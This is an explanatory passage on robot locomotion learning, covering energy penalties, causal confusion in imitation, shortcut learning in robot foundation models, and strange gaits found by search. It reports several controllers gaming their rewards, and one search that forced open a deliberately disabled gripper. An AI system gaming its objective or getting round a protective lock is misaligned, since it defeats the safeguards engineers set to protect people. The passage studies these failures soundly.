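A designer with no recordings can penalise the energy that the motors use. Like the dog recordings, this can produce different gaits at different speeds. Suppose a robot needs $20 + 60v^2$ watts to walk at $v$ metres per second and $50 + 20v^2$ watts to trot. At 0.5 metres per second, walking takes 35 watts and trotting takes 55. At 1.5 metres per second, walking takes 155 watts and trotting takes 95. Trotting takes less power above about 0.87 metres per second, so a policy that saves energy will switch gaits there without a reward term for gait.

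Fu, Kumar and colleagues (2021) tested an energy cost in *Minimizing Energy Consumption Leads to the Emergence of Gaits in Legged Robots*. Under their policies, a four-legged robot walked at low speed, trotted at medium speed and used a bouncing gait at high speed, both in simulation and in the real world. On rough ground, its steps became irregular, as also happens in animals.

The energy term replaced instructions about the gait, but the designers still had to specify the task. A robot that minimises energy alone should stand still or lie down, so the reward also had terms for matching a target speed and for not drifting sideways or turning, plus a bonus for staying upright. The designers also had to choose the weight of the energy term, with the risks already described for any penalty. They trained policies at separate speeds before combining them into one that could change gait as the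 command changed.

The A1 results suggest that an energy cost would easily remove some pathological gaits. At 0.4 metres per second, the vibrating policy used 13 times as much energy per distance as the policy trained on dog recordings, so even a modest penalty would probably have removed the incentive to vibrate.

An energy penalty would not prevent other pathologies. Mechanical power is torque multiplied by joint velocity, so a motor that presses a motionless joint against its stop does no mechanical work. A penalty on mechanical work would therefore not discourage the jammed waist of Bora's humanoid, although a real motor would heat up. Heat grows roughly with the square of the torque, so a penalty on squared torque would discourage it. An energy penalty can even favour a pathological solution. The tall creatures that Sims evolved moved by falling over, which takes almost no work from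 the motors.

### Does copying demonstrations avoid these problems?

The methods so far combine examples with a reward. *Behavioural cloning* uses only examples, training a network to predict a demonstrator's next action from what the demonstrator could observe. This leaves no reward to hack, but accuracy on recorded data is still a proxy for doing the task.

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes how learning from examples can fail. Suppose a network learns to drive from recordings that show a dashboard light, which comes on whenever the driver brakes. Because the light predicts braking, the network learns to brake when the light is on. When the network itself drives, the light stays off until it brakes, so it never brakes. A network that can't see the dashboard has to learn from the road, and it drives better even though it has less information.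 *Causal confusion* means mistaking an effect of the demonstrator's action, or something that merely accompanies it, for its cause.

A robot's own last command can mislead its controller in the same way as the brake light. If a driver brakes five times in 1,000 recorded moments, for 20 moments each time, the command changes only ten times, so the rule "repeat the last command" predicts 99 per cent of the recording correctly. But a car that starts with the brake off and follows this rule will never brake.

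De Haan and colleagues produced the effect deliberately by adding the previous action to the network's input, for instance as a number on the screen of an Atari game. The copied policies performed worse with this extra information. To remedy this, they trained a network that works with many different subsets of its inputs, then found the right subset by running the policy or by asking an expert what to do in a few chosen situations. More recordings of the same kind wouldn't help, because the light would come on with the brake in those too.

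The G1's policy also receives its previous output, but reinforcement learning largely avoids this error. Training runs the policy and scores the results, so a policy that only repeats its previous output soon falls and receives little reward.

Copied policies also have trouble in situations that the demonstrations don't cover. Liao and colleagues used their tracking policies to provide demonstrations for a *diffusion model*, which generates short plans of movement by gradually removing noise from random ones. An operator can steer it with a simple cost function, such as the difference between the robot's speed and the speed commanded by a joystick. If the robot fell or a support frame blocked it, the model mostly kept the robot still. This didn't achieve walking, but it was convenient because a person could safely put the robot back on its feet, whereas policies trained by reinforcement learning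 often thrash about. The model also tended to continue its current skill when the requested one was very different.

How the demonstrations were described also mattered. The model followed joystick commands in 80 per cent of 50 trials when it predicted the positions of body parts, but failed every time when it predicted joint angles. Liao and colleagues explain that small errors in the angles add up along a limb.

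### Shortcuts in robot foundation models

The largest policies trained by copying are *vision-language-action models*, which take camera images and a written instruction and output robot commands. They are *foundation models*, large networks trained on broad data for many tasks, and most of their robot training is copying demonstrations. If every demonstration in one kitchen shows someone putting the bowl on the plate, the model can predict the movement from the image alone and lose no accuracy by ignoring the instruction. Machine-learning researchers call this a *shortcut*.

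Two studies tested models that score well on LIBERO, a widely used simulated benchmark of manipulation tasks, under changed conditions. In *LIBERO-PRO* (2025), success rates fell from above 90 per cent to zero. The models still made the grasping movement after researchers replaced the target with an irrelevant object, and their output stayed the same when the instructions were garbled. In *LIBERO-Plus* (2025), modest changes to factors such as the camera's viewpoint and the robot's starting position cut success from 95 per cent to below 30 per cent.

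*LIBERO-Plus* found that its models tended to ignore instructions completely, so their success with reworded instructions does not show that they understood language well. The garbled and ignored instructions are the clearest evidence of a shortcut in either study. A drop in success after the camera moves is harder to interpret, because a model that relied on all the right features might also fail from an unfamiliar angle.

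*Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (Xing, Luo and colleagues, 2025) traces the problem to the training data. Large robot datasets combine collections from many laboratories. Each collection has little variety, and the collections differ greatly from one another, so irrelevant details such as the background can reveal which task the robot should do. Adding another laboratory's recordings of its own tasks in its own room may therefore do little to remove the shortcut. Demonstrations of several tasks in the same scene should do more, because the model then has to read the instruction to know which movement to make. Xing and colleagues also found that carefully chosen alterations to existing recordings reduced reliance on shortcuts, both in simulation and on real robots.

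## Are strange solutions always bad, and what do constraints cost?

Every constraint rules out some movements, and these can include good ones as well as bad. Some of the harm is easy to see. If a penalty on motor commands stops a policy exploring, or a penalty on effort leaves the robot standing still, the designer sees a robot that does nothing. The loss of a useful movement nobody had thought of is much harder to notice, because that movement never appears in training.

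### The humanoid that moved on its hips

In simulated walking tasks, an attempt often ends as soon as the robot's torso drops below a set height. Dharna and colleagues explain that this cut-off saves computing time and makes learning easier. Without it, a robot might walk well for ten seconds, then fall and thrash for the rest of the attempt, losing reward for the energy it wastes. Training algorithms evaluate each action by the reward that follows it, so the thrashing also lowers the value assigned to the good steps before the fall.

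Suppose every step of walking earns a reward of 1, the discount factor is 0.99, and the robot will fall 50 steps from now. The discounted reward for those 50 steps is 39.5. If a long attempt continues after the fall, each step of thrashing might earn anywhere from 0 to −1, depending on how the robot lands. The return from the present step could then be anywhere from 39.5 to −21, although the step itself was equally good each time. If the attempt is cut off at the fall, the return is always 39.5, so the algorithm needs fewer attempts to learn that the step was good.

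The cut-off also rules out every way of moving with a low torso, such as crawling, rolling or sliding. It ends the attempt before the robot can test any of them or practise getting up. Some cut-offs are stricter. In *Is Curiosity All You Need?* (2021), a simulated humanoid's ten-second attempt ends early if its hips tilt more than 15 degrees from upright.

*Proximal Policy Gradient Arborescence for Quality Diversity Reinforcement Learning* (Batra, Fontaine and colleagues, 2023) describes an algorithm that collects many different gaits instead of a single best one. It sorts a humanoid's gaits into a grid by how much of the time each foot touches the ground, and looks for a high-scoring policy for every cell. On a simulated humanoid, its best policy scored about the same as the best from ordinary proximal policy optimisation (9,677 against 9,651). But it filled 98.7 per cent of the grid, while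 the policies that ordinary training produced along the way filled less than 1 per cent. Ordinary training can reach a top score while trying very few of the gaits a body can perform.

The team then wondered what the algorithm would find without the cut-off. They had assumed that a robot could not walk with almost no foot contact, since it has to put its feet down. They told Dharna and colleagues that the humanoid immediately fell over and learned to push itself along with its hips, as if gliding, with its torso and hands in the air. Each foot touched the ground close to 0 per cent of the time.

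This is a recollection of a simulated result, and it gives no speed to compare with walking. It shows that the cut-off had kept a way of moving from being found, but not that this way was better. Removing a cut-off can also let controllers earn reward without doing the task, as in *DeepMimic*, where fallen characters mimed their movements lying down.

### The hexapod that walked on its back

*Robots that can adapt like animals* (Cully, Clune and colleagues, 2014) describes an earlier search for the fastest gait of a six-legged robot, or *hexapod*, for every combination of foot contact times. One combination required that all six feet never touch the ground, which the team thought impossible. Lehman and colleagues report that the simulated robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows. The measurement ignored the first few tenths of a second, so any foot contact during the flip didn't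 count.

In their collections of anecdotes, Lehman and colleagues list this gait among solutions that were unexpected but valid, while Dharna and colleagues call it an exploit. "Valid" seems the better description, because the explicit goal of the search was a fast gait without foot contact, and the robot produced one.

The gait might not be useful on the physical robot. The real hexapod used a depth camera mounted on top to measure how far it had walked. When damage made the robot flip over, the camera could report several metres of travel that had not happened, so Cully and colleagues counted any distance below zero or above two metres as zero. A robot walking on its back would be lying on its camera, and its gait would probably have counted as a failure.

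### How unusual gaits helped a damaged robot

Cully and colleagues wanted so many gaits because a damaged robot may need one that would be a poor choice for an intact robot. Their method first builds a map of gaits in simulation, sorted by how much of the time each leg touches the ground. Each of the six legs has five possible levels, from 0 to 100 per cent, which gives 5⁶ = 15,625 combinations. The search starts with 400 random controllers. It then repeatedly copies a controller from the map, changes some of its settings at random and simulates the result for five seconds. The new gait goes into the map if it is faster than the stored gait with the same contact pattern, or if no gait is stored for that pattern.

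After 40 million trials, the map held about 13,000 gaits. The trials add up to more than six years of robot time, but the search took about two weeks on one computer and has to run only once for each robot design.

When the real robot slows down, it tries the gait that the map predicts will be fastest and measures the actual speed. It then corrects its predictions for similar gaits as well. After the first test, the new prediction for a gait $x$ is approximately

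$$\mu(x) = P(x) + k\,\big(\text{measured speed} - \text{predicted speed}\big)$$

where $P(x)$ is the speed in the map and $k$ runs from 1 for the tested gait toward 0 for very different ones. Suppose the tested gait should have reached 0.30 metres per second but reached only 0.10. With the settings that Cully and colleagues used, the prediction falls by 0.15 for a gait in which one leg spends 25 percentage points more or less of its time on the ground. It falls by only 0.01 if that leg's contact time differs by 100 points. One failure therefore rules out a whole family of gaits, and the robot moves on to another. It stops when a tested gait reaches at least 90 per cent of the best remaining prediction.

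The table gives the median speed over 40 runs in each condition, next to the speed of a standard hand-designed gait that alternates between two sets of three legs.

| Condition of the robot | Hand-designed gait (m/s) | Gait found with the map (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| One leg shortened by half | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| One leg without power | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| One leg missing | 0.04 | 0.21 |
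| Two legs missing | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| Makeshift repair to one leg | 0.12 | 0.30 |

In the four damaged conditions, the robot typically needed 66 seconds and eight trials to recover, though the slowest 5 per cent of runs took more than 134 seconds. The hand-designed gait is an easy standard to beat because it could not adapt. A better comparison is a similar trial-and-error search run directly on the controller's settings, without the map, which found no working gait. *Reset-free Trial-and-Error Learning for Robot Damage Recovery* (Chatzilygeroudis, Vassiliades and Mouret, 2016) later tested a damaged hexapod that had to reach a series of targets among obstacles. The robot reached them and, without human help, recovered most of its ability to walk.

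After the hexapod lost a leg, most of the gaits that still worked well were ones that hardly used that leg. Such a gait looks like a defect on an intact robot. Reeve's shared weights, which stopped simulated robots from leaving legs idle, would probably have excluded many of these gaits, as would a reward term for using all six legs equally.

But the hexapod's controller, which was not a neural network, was heavily constrained. Thirty-six numbers set the size, timing and shape of a smooth wave that repeated once a second at each joint, and a fixed rule kept the lower part of every leg vertical. No choice of those numbers could make a motor switch between its extremes at every time step. The experiment therefore supports leaving leg coordination unconstrained, but it provides little evidence against limiting how the motors move.

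### Letting the terrain reject careless gaits

A designer can also avoid some hand-written constraints by making the training environment harder. In *Emergence of Locomotion Behaviours in Rich Environments* (2017), Heess and colleagues trained several simulated bodies on varied terrain and obstacles with a simple reward based on forward progress. The bodies learned to run, jump, crouch and turn where the terrain required it, without reward terms for those skills.

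Obstacles help by reducing the reward that careless gaits earn. Suppose one gait drags its feet and moves at 1.1 metres per second, while another lifts them and moves at 1.0. In 20 seconds on flat ground, the dragging gait covers 22 metres and the lifting gait 20, so a reward for progress favours dragging. If there is a small step every 5 metres, and the dragging gait trips and falls at one in ten of these steps, it covers 18.5 metres on average. The lifting gait still covers 20 if it never trips, so it now scores higher without an added reward term for foot height.

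The terrain is still a deliberate constraint, because a designer chooses it. If no obstacle in training requires crouching, the robot may never learn to crouch. But choosing terrain requires different knowledge from writing penalties. An engineer can measure the stairs in a building without knowing the best way for a particular robot to climb them. An engineer who penalizes body tilt is assuming something about how the robot should move, and that assumption may be wrong, as it was when limits on style kept Solo-12 from climbing onto a platform.

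Varied terrain also penalises only faults that slow the robot down or make it fall, not those that only heat its motors or wear its gears. If Bora's humanoid twisted its waist for balance, training on more difficult terrain would have rewarded the twisting more.

### Letting the body prevent falls

A stable body also removes the need for some constraints. A hexapod can lift three legs and stand on the other three without tipping over, as long as its centre of mass stays above the triangle between those feet. A trotting four-legged robot has only two feet down at a time, and a walking humanoid often has one. A clumsy step usually slows a hexapod down rather than making it fall.

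This is why the physical hexapod mentioned earlier could learn to walk within 20 minutes from a reward for speed alone. It is probably the best evidence that a robot can sometimes do without a long list of penalties, since it learned on hardware and could not exploit a simulator's errors. However, it used the same kind of rhythm-generating controller as the four-legged robot in *Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need*. Training explores by changing that controller's parameters once per attempt instead of adding noise to every command, which keeps the movements smooth. The hexapod's legs and rhythm therefore prevented much of the bad movement that penalties discourage in other robots.

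According to the same paper, safety constraints are necessary when a robot lacks redundant legs or when a fall would be destructive. The paper's own robot, which is much heavier, tilted too far in simulation when speed was the only reward. A small hexapod can learn by making mistakes that would break a heavier robot or injure someone beside it.

### Telling a discovery from a pathology

The strongest reply to the case for strange solutions is that a simulator doesn't show the damage they do. A real humanoid that slid along on its hips would scrape its casing and might break any parts mounted there. People nearby could also find it hard to predict where it would go next. A score based on forward speed would not penalize either problem.

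The reply justifies keeping a strange gait off a robot until someone has tested it, but not preventing a simulator from ever finding it. A fall in simulation wastes only computing time, so a designer can loosen the cut-off in some runs and see what appears. The designer can then restore the limits on torque, joint angles and contact forces before anything reaches hardware. Searching this widely takes a lot of computing, though, and someone has to look through the results.

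To tell a discovery from a pathology, a designer can test whether the behaviour still serves the robot's purpose on the real machine. The designer should write down that purpose before watching the behaviour, for instance "carry a 2-kilogram parcel across the building without help". The test should cover what the training score left out, such as motor temperature, contact by parts of the robot other than its feet, and unfamiliar floors. An ordinary gait should go through the same test, because it may have faults too. The first trials can use a support frame, low speeds and a run-time filter.

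Some strange behaviours work well on real robots. Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici evolved controllers for small two-wheeled robots that had to drive toward a light. The textbook solution steers gently left and right, but many of their robots spun toward the light in loops. Lehman and colleagues report that spinning kept working at high motor speeds where the textbook method failed, coped better with differences between individual robots, and made the robots less likely to get stuck in corners. Spinning looked inefficient, but it was a discovery because it worked on physical robots. The damaged hexapod's limping gaits also worked on real hardware, where they restored much of its speed, at least on short walks.

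Other strange solutions would fail or remain unresolved. The upside-down walk would fail on any robot that needs the camera on its back. Nobody has reported a hardware test of the humanoid's hip gait. A test of Bora's twisted waist would have to measure how hot the motor gets while it presses against the stop, and check whether the robot can still carry anything.

Whether a strange solution is bad also depends on the purpose. In another experiment that Lehman and colleagues describe, researchers disabled a robot arm's gripper so it could not open or close. The search found movements that struck a box at an angle that forced the fingers open, and the arm then held the box firmly. This would be a clever recovery if the gripper's motor had failed during a job, but a safety breach if an engineer had locked the gripper to protect people's hands.

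A good gait can fail on hardware because the simulator had the wrong friction or motor delay. If so, the designer should correct the simulator and train again before rejecting the gait. A gait that passes an afternoon of testing may still wear out a gearbox within a month.
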